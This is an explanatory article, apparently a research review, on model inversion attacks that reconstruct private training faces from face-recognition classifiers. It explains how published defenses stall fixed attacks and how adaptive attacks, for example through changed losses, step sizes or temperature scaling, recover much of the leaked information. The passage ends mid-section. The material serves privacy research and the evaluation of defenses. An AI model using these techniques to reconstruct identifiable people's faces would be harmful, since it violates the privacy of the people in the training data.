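# Adaptive attacks that break published model inversion defenses

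## Model inversion, the defenses against it and what an adaptive attack is

A model inversion attack uses a trained classifier to reconstruct what the classes in its training data look like. In the usual example, a company trains a face recognition network to tell 530 people apart, with one class per person, and keeps the training photographs private. An attacker who has the network but none of the photographs searches for images that the network assigns to person 12 with high confidence. If the search succeeds, it produces a face that an acquaintance of person 12 would recognize. The network under attack is the *target model*, its training photographs are the *private data*, and pictures of other people that the attacker can gather, for instance from the web, are the *public data*.

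*Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces model inversion to a 2014 paper by Matthew Fredrikson and co-workers, whose attack inferred patients' genetic markers from a linear regression model for drug dosing. A year later, Fredrikson's group reconstructed faces from shallow networks, with blurry results. Convincing attacks on deep networks followed in 2019, and researchers have since published many defenses, which change how a classifier is trained or filter its outputs and are meant to stop attackers from reconstructing the faces in its training data. The evidence for these defenses is often a low score under a *fixed attack*, meaning a published attack run with its original loss, optimizer and settings, whatever the defense.

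### A likeness, seldom a photograph

Model inversion attacks seldom reconstruct an exact training photograph, and most attackers no longer try to. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022) note in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* that early attacks aimed at exact training images, whereas later ones aim at the whole distribution of images that belong to a class. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal attack as one that produces images whose features match those of the class, even if the style is quite different. The relevant features are those that characterize a person, such as hair color, wrinkles and the distance between the pupils, and not background or clothing. An exact copy was probably out of reach in their experiments anyway, because their image generator draws whole heads against a background and the private images are tight crops of faces.

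Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, point out that a faithful new picture of someone violates privacy just as a training photograph would, so a defense has to protect the class as a whole, not only the individual training images. This is why differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee in the field, helps so little here. It limits how far a model can depend on any single training record, but a model can still learn someone's face from twenty photographs, even if no single one affects it much. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, tested differential privacy on classifiers of handwritten digits because they could not train useful face classifiers with it. Their attack beat a baseline that used only public data, even at a strict privacy setting (ε = 0.1).

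### What the attacker can see

A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how each small change to an image would raise or lower the score for person 12. The attacker can then adjust the image step by step to raise that score. A *black-box* attacker can only submit images and read the model's score for every class. A *label-only* attacker can submit images but sees only which class scored highest.

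Papers use "black-box" differently, and many apply it to any attack without access to the model's weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which studies defenses against a different kind of attack, therefore recommends stating what the adversary knows, including whether a query returns scores or just the top label.

Wang and colleagues give TensorFlow Hub, from which users download whole models, as an example of white-box access, and Microsoft's Azure Cognitive Services, which answer queries, as an example of black-box access. Struppek and colleagues justify assuming white-box access on the ground that hacks and leaks are common and that a malicious cloud provider could read the weights directly. White-box access also tests a defense more severely, because an attacker with the weights can do everything that attackers at the other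 two levels can, and a defense that only alters the model's output scores gives no protection once the weights have leaked.

### The search and its score

Let T be the target model and c the class that the attacker wants to see. Let G be a *generator*, a network that turns a short vector of numbers into a realistic picture. The vector z is the *latent code*. Most current attacks look for the code that solves some version of this problem:

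$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z}\; L_{\text{id}}\big(T(G(z)),\, c\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(z)$$

The identity loss $L_{\text{id}}$ is small when the target model assigns the generated image to class c. The prior term $L_{\text{prior}}$ is small when the image looks like a real photograph, and λ sets its weight. The attacker starts from a random code. The attacker then generates the image, computes the loss, and moves the code slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating these steps dozens or thousands of times.

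Adjusting the pixels directly, without a generator, fails on deep networks. Even a small color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 adjustable numbers, and only a tiny share of their combinations looks like a face. The target model has learned to tell real faces apart, but its response to other images is largely unconstrained, so gradient descent easily finds meaningless patterns that score as high as any real face. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three face classifiers, which assigned the resulting images to the intended people even though the images showed no recognizable face.

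The target model is therefore unreliable for evaluating its own inversion, so Zhang and colleagues used a second model. This *evaluation classifier* is a separate network that the attacker never sees, trained on the same private identities. *Attack accuracy* is the percentage of reconstructions that it assigns to the intended class. If an attack produces 50 images of person 12 and the evaluation classifier recognizes person 12 in 40 of them, attack accuracy for that person is 80%. Random guessing among 530 people would give about 0.2%. Some papers add a top-5 version, which counts a reconstruction if the intended person is among the classifier's five most likely classes. The evaluation classifier should differ from the target model, so that it does not make the same errors, and it should be accurate; the one in this first study reached 96% on the private identities. Even so, biases in that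 one classifier can affect the measured attack accuracy.

By this measure, the pixel search scored 0% against all three networks. The alternative Zhang and colleagues proposed, the generative model-inversion attack (GMI), scored 28%, 44% and 46%. Both the private and public sets came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The private set held 30,000 images of 1,000 people, and the public set held images of other people.

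GMI works in two stages. The attacker first trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the public images. A GAN has a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, and a generator, which is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. GMI adds a training term that favors generators whose images produce different features in the target model's inner layers when the codes differ, because the attacker cannot search for a better code if all the generated faces produce similar features. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the generator and solves the problem above. The identity loss is the negative logarithm of the target's score for class c, and the prior term is the negative of the discriminator's output. GMI multiplies the identity loss by 100 and leaves the prior term unscaled, which is equivalent to λ = 0.01 in the formula.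 It starts from five random codes, takes 1,500 steps from each, and keeps the code with the lowest identity loss.

To test whether GMI's generator could succeed just by drawing plausible faces, Zhang and colleagues ran a version that generated faces from public data without consulting the target model. The faces looked real, but attack accuracy was 0%, so what GMI recovered about the private people came from the target model.

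### The Plug and Play Attack

Most recent defenses are tested against a later white-box attack, the Plug and Play Attack (PPA) of Struppek and colleagues. Earlier attacks trained their own GAN, and some trained a new one for every target model. PPA is more convenient because it reuses an existing generator, StyleGAN2, against any face classifier. StyleGAN2 had already been trained on 70,000 high-quality portraits from the photo site Flickr. Producing 200 candidate images for a class takes about five minutes on a single graphics processor.

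One part of StyleGAN2 maps a random vector to an intermediate code of 512 numbers, and the other generates the image from that code. PPA adjusts the intermediate code in three stages.

1. **Choosing starting codes.** The attacker draws 2,000 random codes (5,000 for models trained on CelebA) and generates an image from each. The target model scores every image and its mirror image. For each class, the attacker keeps the 200 codes with the highest average score.
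2. **Optimizing them.** At each step the attacker generates the image, crops it to the face, shrinks it to the target's input size and cuts out a random patch covering 90 to 100% of it, so that the search cannot settle on a pattern that works only at one exact position. The target model scores the patch, and an optimizer called Adam adjusts the code with a step size of 0.005. This goes on for 50 steps on FaceScrub, a set of 530 celebrities, and for 70 on CelebA.
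3. **Final selection.** By now nearly all 200 images get a score close to 1 from the target, the misleading ones included. To sort them, the attacker cuts 100 random patches from each, this time covering only 50 to 90% of the image, and averages the target's scores. Images with the right features hold up under this treatment, whereas the scores of spurious ones drop sharply. The attacker keeps the best 50.

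PPA departs from the general formula in dropping the prior term. A discriminator pulls images toward the public data, and Struppek and colleagues wanted the search free to move toward the private data instead. They also replaced the usual identity loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the class's raw score equals the predicted probability minus one. Once the target model is 99% sure, that gradient has shrunk to a hundredth, and the image stops changing whether or not it resembles anyone. PPA uses the Poincaré distance:

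$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

Here u is the vector of raw class scores divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v is zero everywhere except for 0.9999 at the intended class. As u nears the edge of the unit ball, the denominator approaches zero and the distance changes steeply, which keeps the gradient from vanishing at high confidence.

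Against a FaceScrub classifier, PPA reached an attack accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 13.1% for GMI. Part of that gap comes from GMI's older and simpler GAN, which Struppek and colleagues had to adapt to a higher resolution. VMI, an intermediate attack using the same StyleGAN2 as PPA, scored 61.6%.

Struppek and colleagues altered PPA one part at a time and ran it against a single undefended FaceScrub model, and the results are more informative about defenses.

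| Version of PPA | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 93.95% |
| Starting codes picked at random from the 2,000 | 90.25% |
| No crop to the face | 84.48% |
| No final selection | 80.46% |
| Discriminator term added | 79.43% |
| Cross-entropy in place of the Poincaré loss | 76.02% |

The target model was the same in every row, so it held the same information about the same people. A reader who saw only the last row might overestimate the model's privacy by 18 points. Attack accuracy depends on both the attack and the model, and the choice of attack can change it a lot even when the model has no defense.

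### What the defenses change

As Wang and colleagues remark, a classifier that ignored its input would leak nothing but would be useless, so every defense is a compromise between privacy and usefulness. Zhang and colleagues formalized this compromise by proving that if, for every class, one model draws more predictive power from the sensitive features than another, then an attacker who makes the best use of the models' probabilities will get closer to the truth with the first model. The theorem applies to an ideal attacker and does not establish whether a search with a particular loss and step size will match that attacker's result.

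Two early defenses tackle the compromise in the training loss. Mutual information regularization, or MID, adds a penalty on the information that the prediction $\hat{Y}$ carries about the input X:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(y, f(x))] + \lambda\, I(X;\hat{Y})$$

That quantity is too costly to compute for a neural network, so in practice MID penalizes an upper bound, the information that an inner layer Z carries about X. Peng and colleagues object that the penalty fights the very thing training is for. In their demonstration, which used a different measure of dependence, raising the weight from 5 to 20 took a face classifier's accuracy from about 85% to about 0.15%. Their own defense, BiDO, penalizes the dependence between the input and each inner layer $Z_j$ and at the same time rewards dependence between that layer and the correct label:

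$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_x \sum_j d(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_j d(Z_j, Y)$$

Later defenses alter the labels, the architecture or the training images instead of using information measures. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, describe and attack the first eight defenses in the table below. The last two filter the model's outputs, so they apply only when the attacker doesn't have the weights.

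| Defense | What it changes |
|---|---|
| MID | Training loss: penalizes information about the input in an inner layer |
| BiDO | Training loss: lowers the inner layers' dependence on the input, raises their dependence on the label |
| NegLS (negative label smoothing) | Training labels: gives the wrong classes slightly negative weight, which makes the model overconfident |
| TL-DMI | Which layers learn: keeps the early layers of a publicly pre-trained network frozen and trains only the deeper ones on private data |
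| RoLSS | Architecture: removes the skip connection, a shortcut around layers, in the network's last stage |
| RoLSS-SSF | Architecture: weakens that skip connection instead of removing it |
| Trap-MID | Training data: plants a trigger pattern for each class, to draw the search toward the trigger and away from the face |
| MIDRE | Training data: blanks out random parts of the private images |
| Purifier | Output scores: makes them less dispersed before the user sees them |
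| SSD (Stealthy Shield Defense) | Output scores: adjusts them after the model has made its prediction |

NegLS, RoLSS and Trap-MID are explicitly designed to disrupt the attacker's search by interfering with the gradients that an attack like PPA follows. It is an open question for each whether the defense removes information about the face from the model or only makes it harder to recover using those gradients.

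### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Machine-learning security researchers first faced this question with *adversarial examples*, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. Attackers find these alterations by following gradients, much as in model inversion. From about 2014, researchers proposed one defense after another, and many looked strong until someone designed an attack that took the defense into account.

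Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defenses from ICLR 2018, whose designers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the weights. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which left the classifier as easy to fool as before but kept the attack from finding a useful direction in which to change the input. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the six randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, and its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random resizings to cancel out the randomness, and accuracy fell to zero.

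The standard definition of an *adaptive attack* comes from this work. It is an attack built after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of the defense and limited only by the stated threat model. Establishing a defense would require showing that no attack can succeed, so a single successful attack is enough to refute it.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses tested with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined without needing new techniques, although almost all of these defenses had been tested with adaptive attacks. A common fault was that authors had reused an "adaptive" attack designed for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. No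 single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Smith and colleagues argue that model inversion has yet to absorb this. A low attack accuracy can mean that the model is private, or it can mean that the search failed, and the number alone does not distinguish the two. So far as the evaluation classifier judges correctly, a measured leak is a lower bound on the real one. For a model M and any collection of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ that includes the fixed one,

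$$\text{Acc}(a_{\text{fixed}}, M) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{Acc}(a, M) \;\le\; \sup_{a}\, \text{Acc}(a, M)$$

and only the term on the right describes the model's exposure. The distance between the terms can be considerable. On one FaceScrub classifier trained with NegLS, Smith and colleagues raised attack accuracy from 10.5% to 69.2% by changing PPA's loss and step size and nothing else.

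In one respect, a broken attack is harder to detect in model inversion than in research on adversarial examples. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool a classifier, so an unlimited adversarial attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time must be broken. Athalye and colleagues list this among their warning signs. Model inversion has no such check, because a model may hold too little information about a person for any attack to succeed, and nobody knows in advance what the best possible reconstruction would score.

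The benefit that a paper claims for its defense is even less reliable, because it is the difference between two of these lower bounds, one for the defended model and one for an undefended model of the same kind. That difference can be larger or smaller than the true benefit. If a fixed attack does nearly as well as possible against the undefended model but falls well short of the best possible attack against the defended one, the comparison overstates the protection. This is likely when the defense reshapes gradients.

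## How defended models stall a fixed attack, and what their authors tested

PPA relies on the target model in all three stages, and a defense can disrupt any of them. BiDO, MIDRE and NegLS make the model highly confident about faces that look nothing like the intended person, so the search reaches its goal too soon. RoLSS weakens the gradients that the search follows. Trap-MID plants a pattern that satisfies the attacker's loss more easily than the right face does.

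### High confidence in strangers

In NegLS, the overconfidence follows directly from the training labels. An ordinary label is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. With a smoothing factor α and C classes, label smoothing changes these values to 1 − α + α/C and α/C. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, set α to −0.05. With 530 people, the label is then about 1.05 for the right person and −0.0001 for everyone else. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the raw score $o_j$ of class j is

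$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_j} = p_j - y_j$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability and $y_j$ the label. No probability can reach 1.05 or fall below zero, so training never stops raising the right person's score and lowering the others. In ordinary training the same push fades as the probability approaches 1.

Struppek and colleagues illustrated the consequence with a small network that sorts points on a plane into three classes. Their attack started from a point in one class and followed the gradient until the network was more than 95% confident that the point belonged to another. Against an ordinary network, the attack took 763 steps, and the point ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. Against a network trained with negative smoothing, it took 53 steps, and the point ended close to the boundary between the classes, far from any training data. Running the attack for 5,000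 steps did not bring the point closer to the data.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, looked for the same effect in face classifiers. They showed each model faces of people outside its training set and averaged the highest probability it gave to any class for each face. A reliable model should give low values, since none of its classes is correct. The table shows their results for one architecture, ResNet-152, trained on FaceScrub. The last column gives the correlation between this average confidence and attack accuracy across eight versions of a defense, trained with different settings but similar in test accuracy.

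| Model | Mean confidence on unseen faces | PPA attack accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.42 | 85.9% | |
| BiDO | 0.60 | 49.4% | −0.96 |
| MIDRE | 0.88 | 23.3% | −0.94 |
| NegLS | 0.90 | 16.0% | −0.91 |
| TL-DMI | 0.48 | 25.9% | |
| Trap-MID | 0.35 | 70.4% | |
| BiDO+ | 0.22 | 52.4% | |

They call high confidence on unfamiliar faces *false certainty*. This matters in practice because a face recognition system often has to reject strangers. When the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of images of known people, the undefended model also accepts 19% of images of strangers, and the NegLS model accepts 98%.

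The correlations are strong but do not show that higher confidence lowers attack accuracy, since strengthening a defense could change each for separate reasons. To see how one might lead to the other, Zhang, Lan and colleagues followed individual searches. At each step they recorded the target's confidence in the intended class, the size of the gradient, and the distance from the current image to the nearest private photograph of the intended person. They measured that distance in the features of FaceNet, a separate face recognition network.

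Against the undefended model, confidence rose gradually as the distance fell, but against a defended model it came close to its maximum early, when the distance had barely changed. The gradient then shrank and the search stalled. Zhang, Lan and colleagues call this *premature saturation*. A map of confidence over a two-dimensional slice of the generator's codes showed why it happened. In the undefended model, high confidence covered a small region around the intended person, but in the defended model it covered broad regions that included other people's faces.

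A shrinking gradient cannot be the whole explanation, because PPA's optimizer, Adam, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. A small gradient that kept pointing toward the right face would still move the code at nearly the usual pace. The direction must also go wrong, and Struppek and colleagues had already found that it does. They ran searches from 1,000 starting codes and compared the gradient at each step with the previous one. Successive gradients pointed in similar directions on the undefended model, but on the NegLS model they changed direction often, and later ones were sometimes at right angles to the one before or opposed to it. Replacing PPA's Poincaré loss with cross-entropy did not stabilize the gradients.

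Struppek and colleagues also tested which stage of PPA is most affected by NegLS, by switching between an undefended model and a NegLS model in one stage while keeping the others fixed. When the undefended model was used both to choose the starting codes and to guide the optimization, attack accuracy was 83.3% without final selection. It fell to 70.2% when the NegLS model was used to choose the codes, and to 17.1% when it was used to guide the optimization instead. In final selection, the two models picked almost equally good images from the same set of results.

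NegLS lowers test accuracy by a few points, but the drop does not explain these results. Struppek and colleagues stopped training an undefended model when it reached about the same test accuracy as the NegLS model, just under 92%. PPA still scored 89.7% against it, compared with 14.3% against the NegLS model.

### The temperature test

If false certainty stalls the search, lowering the model's confidence should revive it. Zhang, Lan and colleagues tested this with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities:

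$$p_c = \frac{e^{o_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{o_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the classes for any image, so test accuracy stays the same.

Raising T from 4 to 35 on a defended model lowered its mean confidence on unseen faces from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84%. (The paper's introduction gives 24% instead of 29%.) Sharpening an undefended model raised its confidence on unseen faces from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

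Zhang, Lan and colleagues write that they softened all three defended models, but they give only one set of figures, without naming the model. It was probably the NegLS model trained on FaceScrub with DenseNet-121, another standard architecture. Their main results list an attack accuracy of 30.7% for that model and 90.1% for its undefended counterpart. Its test accuracy of 93.4% is also close to the roughly 94% in the temperature test, and none of their BiDO or MIDRE models matches as well.

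It is less clear how temperature could have affected the attack at all. PPA's loss does not use probabilities. It uses the raw scores divided by the sum of their absolute values, and the temperature cancels out:

$$\frac{o/T}{\lVert o/T\rVert_1} = \frac{o}{\lVert o\rVert_1}$$

The loss and its gradient are therefore the same at T = 4 and T = 35. Temperature can still affect the choice of starting codes and final images, because PPA ranks both by probability. An overconfident model may give many images probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1. PPA then cannot rank those images, and softening would separate them.

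But better selection is unlikely to account for a gain of 55 points. In Struppek and colleagues' stage-by-stage experiment, a search guided by NegLS reached only 17.1% attack accuracy even when an undefended model had chosen the starting codes. In a separate run, letting an undefended model make the final selection raised accuracy from 14.4% to 17.8%. Selection doesn't easily explain the effect of sharpening either. In the original tests of PPA, sharpening lowered attack accuracy by 34 points, while using random starting codes lowered it by about 4 and skipping the final selection by about 13.

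Temperature probably also affected the loss, perhaps because the attack computed the loss from the scaled probabilities instead of the raw scores. Zhang, Lan and colleagues do not discuss this, and they list the default Poincaré loss among their settings. If the loss did use probabilities, the test is good evidence that false certainty stalls a search using such a loss. It is much weaker evidence about PPA's standard loss, which ignores the overall scale of the scores.

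How this happens hardly matters for the defended model's privacy. Dividing the scores by 35, which anyone with the weights can do, closed most of the gap to the undefended model. The defended model evidently still held most of the information the attack needed.

Confidence does not fully explain attack accuracy, even in this test. At T = 35, the defended model was slightly less confident about strangers than the undefended one, yet attack accuracy was 6 points lower. Among the overconfident models, the sharpened undefended model had a mean confidence of 0.94 and an attack accuracy of 56%, while the defended model had a mean confidence of 0.90 and an attack accuracy of only 29%.

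Other defenses do not follow the pattern. TL-DMI cut attack accuracy to 25.9% with confidence only slightly above the undefended model's. Trap-MID's confidence was below the undefended model's, although it offered little protection in this comparison, with attack accuracy at 70.4%. BiDO+, a later version of BiDO, also trains on images of strangers to make the model less confident about them. It cut BiDO's confidence from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose by only 3 points. False certainty may therefore contribute little to BiDO's resistance, despite having the strongest correlation of the three. Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images, also resisted the attack without raising confidence.

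### Partial faces and weaker gradients

MIDRE blanks out a square in every training image, at a new random position each time the image is used. The square covers at least 10% of the image and at most 40% or 80%, depending on the setting. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, attribute the defense's effect to a mismatch between the features of reconstructed faces and those of complete ones. An attack tends to produce images whose features match those of the training data, which here are incomplete faces. In their plots, the features of reconstructions from a MIDRE model overlapped with those of the partly erased photographs but only partially with those of the complete ones. The model still recognized complete photographs because their features stayed far from those of other people's photographs.

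To test whether the defense works simply by showing the model less, Tran and colleagues hid the same share of pixels in different ways. Without a defense, PPA's attack accuracy against a FaceScrub classifier was 87.1%. Blanking 40% of every image at random positions lowered this to 27.8%, and keeping each image's blank square in one place lowered it to 28.5%. Leaving out 40% of the images in each round of training gave no protection, with attack accuracy at 89.0%, so the amount of hidden data does not explain the defense's effect.

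Tran and colleagues conclude that MIDRE works because the model is never trained on a whole face at once. But when the erased square is placed at random, it moves every round, so over 100 rounds the model is trained on all parts of each photograph many times. Their explanation is also compatible with false certainty, because a model that has learned to recognize someone from 60% of a face may give that person a very high probability before the search has found the rest.

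RoLSS changes the path that gradients take through the network. In many image classifiers, a skip connection adds a block's input x to its output F(x). With a scaling factor k on the skip connection, the output and its derivative are

$$y = F(x) + kx, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x} + kI$$

where I is the identity matrix. In an ordinary network k is 1, so part of the gradient passes straight back toward the image, whatever the block computes. RoLSS sets k to 0 in the last stage, and the whole gradient then has to pass through the block. Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, found that this lowers attack accuracy across several architectures. On ResNet-101, RoLSS had 2.1 points higher test accuracy than BiDO and 8.5 points lower attack accuracy. The milder RoLSS-SSF sets k to 0.2, or to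 0.01 in networks that append the input to the output instead of adding it, and recovers some of the lost test accuracy.

The classifier trains without the skip connection, so removing it also changes what the network learns. The comparison with BiDO therefore does not show whether RoLSS removes information about faces or only weakens the gradient.

### A planted trigger

Trap-MID gives the search something else to find. Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, create a faint pattern, or trigger, for every class and train the model to assign any image containing it to that class. To insert the trigger $k_y$ for class y into an image x, they blend the two:

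$$\Pi_y(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, k_y$$

Here α is the blend ratio, normally 0.02, so the trigger makes up 2% of the blended image. In their standard setup, clean images get 80% of the weight in the training loss and triggered images get 20%. A discriminator learns to tell triggered images from clean ones, and the triggers change during training to fool it. The training also crops, rotates and flips the images at random, so that the triggers still work when attacks make similar changes.

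An attacker who looks for a realistic image with a high score for person 12 can then succeed by adding person 12's trigger to any face. Liu and Chen support this with a theorem. Let δ measure how much better the model predicts a class from triggered images than from private ones, and let ε measure how far the distribution of triggered images departs from that of ordinary images. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(\Pi_Y(X)\mid Y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(X\mid Y)\big] + (\delta - \varepsilon)$$

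The left side averages over all images and classes, and the right side over private images with their own labels. If triggers are effective and hard to see, the model's probabilities favor triggered images over private ones. Liu and Chen point out that this makes an attack more likely to find the trigger but does not guarantee it. The theorem also does not imply that the model holds less information about the private faces.

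Liu and Chen tested Trap-MID mainly against PLG-MI, a white-box attack that trains a GAN with a separate region of codes for each class. Attack accuracy on CelebA classifiers fell from 95.8% to 6.2%, while the classifiers' test accuracy fell from 86.2% to 81.4%. Liu and Chen then used the model's internal features to check the reconstructions for triggers, with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean images. They classed 79% of the reconstructions as containing a trigger, so the attack's search had mostly found the triggers they planted.

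The protection depends heavily on how visible the triggers are. At a blend ratio of 0.05, PLG-MI still scored 93.9%, but at 0.03 it scored 1.9%. Liu and Chen attribute this to the attack's discriminator, which rejects images with more visible patterns.

### The designers' own adaptive attacks

Struppek and colleagues asked whether NegLS protects the model or only defeats PPA's design. They changed one part of PPA at a time and attacked the same defended FaceScrub classifier. PPA scores about 94% against an undefended model of this kind.

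| Change to PPA | Attack accuracy against NegLS |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| 10,000 candidate starting codes instead of 2,000 | 19.2% |
| Step size 0.0005 instead of 0.005 | 2.7% |
| Step size 0.05 | 19.4% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23.6% |
| Discriminator term added | 12.0% |
| Loss on the raw class score, with a regularization term | 22.8% |

Several changes improved the attack on NegLS, but no single one broke the defense. Switching to cross-entropy raised attack accuracy by 9 points, whereas on an undefended model it had lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the best loss for an undefended model is evidently not the best one for NegLS. Cross-entropy also raised top-5 accuracy from 31% to 56% and brought the reconstructions closer to the private photographs in FaceNet's feature space.

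The test of smaller steps was not very informative because Struppek and colleagues kept everything else fixed, including the number of optimization steps at 50, so steps a tenth as long could cover only about a tenth of the distance. Larger steps raised the score but also quadrupled the average distance to the private photographs, measured in the evaluation classifier's features, which suggests that some searches failed badly.

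Struppek and colleagues did not combine changes to the attack, such as a new loss with a new step size, or small steps with a longer search. Smith and colleagues later changed the loss and step size together and obtained a much larger gain. Struppek and colleagues left open whether attackers could adjust existing attacks to NegLS, and suggested using the distance to the model's decision boundaries.

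Their tests with other published attacks also raised doubts. On low-resolution CelebA classifiers, PLG-MI scored 71% without a defense and 72% with NegLS. A label-only attack scored 49.0% without a defense and 48.7% with NegLS. Liu and Chen attribute PLG-MI's success to its loss, which works on raw scores and so avoids early saturation. The PLG-MI result somewhat overstates the leak, because the images from the NegLS model were of poor quality and varied little. Struppek and colleagues judged that the attack had partly collapsed into producing adversarial examples.

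Tran and colleagues tested MIDRE against an attacker who knows what share of each training image the defense erased. This attacker blanks out squares of that size in the generated images, at changing positions, before passing them to the target model. The blanking brought no gain in either of the two setups they tried, though it should have helped if the only obstacle were the mismatch between the incomplete faces used in training and the complete faces the attacker generates.

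That result is evidence against one simple way around MIDRE, but the adaptation concerned only the masks. If the model already gives near-maximum confidence to a face that looks nothing like the intended person, hiding part of the image does not give the search a better direction. To overcome this false confidence, an attack would have to change how the search uses the scores. Tran and colleagues' results for low-resolution CelebA classifiers give a hint that this could work. MIDRE cut the accuracy of LOMMA, another white-box attack, from 73% to 42% in one version, but lowered PLG-MI's only from 71% to 67%.

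In the most revealing of these tests, Liu and Chen adapted PLG-MI for attackers with two levels of knowledge about Trap-MID. In the first version, PLG-MI+, the attacker knows only that the model contains trapdoors. The attacker runs public photographs through the target model, averages their internal features for each class, and adds a loss term that favors generated images with similar features. This steers the search toward ordinary faces. In the second version, PLG-MI++, the attacker still lacks the triggers but also has the average features of triggered images for each class, and penalizes generated images whose features resemble them.

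| Attack on Trap-MID | Public images from CelebA | Public images from FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| PLG-MI+ | 74.3% | 21.9% |
| PLG-MI++ | 70.4% | 31.0% |

When the public images came from the same collection as the private ones, knowing only that trapdoors exist let the attacker raise accuracy from 6% to 74%. PLG-MI+ scored 98.8% against an undefended model, so the apparent benefit of Trap-MID shrank from about 90 points to 25. The extra information in PLG-MI++ did not raise accuracy further.

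With images from FFHQ, the Flickr portraits used to train PPA's generator, the attacks did much worse, and the additional information helped. PLG-MI+ still reached 89.4% against the undefended model with these images, so the poorer match between public and private data cannot alone explain the low scores. Trap-MID seems to resist this attacker. Liu and Chen correctly emphasize that it remained ahead of MID, BiDO and NegLS in both settings.

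Individual models differed widely from these averages. Liu and Chen trained five Trap-MID classifiers from different random starting points, and the standard deviation of PLG-MI++'s attack accuracy across them was 35 points with CelebA images and 23 with FFHQ. How well the defense resists an informed attacker therefore depends a good deal on chance in training.

Liu and Chen did not adapt PPA in the same way. With Trap-MID's standard settings, unmodified PPA scored 65.9% against a high-resolution CelebA classifier, compared with 80.6% without a defense. They then adapted the defense to the attack by making the triggers fainter and giving them more weight in training, which cut PPA's score to 0.25%. They did not test this version against a PPA attacker who knew about the trapdoors.

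## Changing the attack's loss and step size

Several designers tested their own defenses with a modified attack, but none changed PPA's loss and step size together. The loss determines the direction in which the search moves the latent code, and the step size limits how far the code moves before the search recomputes the direction. An attacker who has the weights can change both without a new generator or more data. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues changed both in attacks on eight published defenses and raised attack accuracy against all of them, although by very different amounts.

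### Three losses

Attacks before PPA usually used cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is $p_c - 1$ with respect to person 12's raw score and $p_j$ with respect to any other person j's. Both shrink as the model becomes more confident.

Adam makes up for much of this by rescaling its steps. But when the model is highly confident, most of the remaining gradient comes from the few people with the next-highest probabilities, so the search keeps separating person 12 from one or two lookalikes and nearly ignores everyone else. If the model is extremely confident, the gradient can also become too small for Adam to rescale properly, because Adam adds a small constant to the number it divides by.

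Struppek and colleagues compared cross-entropy with PPA's Poincaré loss on ten people, using one starting code per person. The cross-entropy gradient shrank quickly as confidence rose, while the Poincaré gradient persisted. From one poor starting face, the search using Poincaré loss changed the features substantially, but the search using cross-entropy stayed close to the original face.

The Poincaré loss keeps its gradient because it uses normalized raw scores instead of probabilities. Suppose person 12's raw score is 20 and each of the other 529 people has a score of 1. The model's probability for person 12 is then above 99.999%, but the normalized score is 20/549, or about 0.04, so the loss is still far from its minimum.

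Because of this normalization, the loss falls whenever another class's raw score moves closer to zero, even if that score rises from below. Suppose a model has three classes with raw scores of 10, 1 and −4, and the first class is the intended one. Raising the third score from −4 to 0 lowers the Poincaré loss from about 8.96 to 7.60, although it slightly reduces the model's probability for the intended class. Against a NegLS model, a search that raises negative scores toward zero may therefore move the scores away from the pattern that real photographs of person 12 produce. This is a conjecture based on the formula, and the published experiments do not test it.

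The third loss applies the NegLS idea to the attack. It is cross-entropy with negatively smoothed labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha} = -\sum_{j} q_j \log p_j, \qquad q_c = 1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad q_j = \frac{\alpha}{C}\;\; (j \neq c)$$

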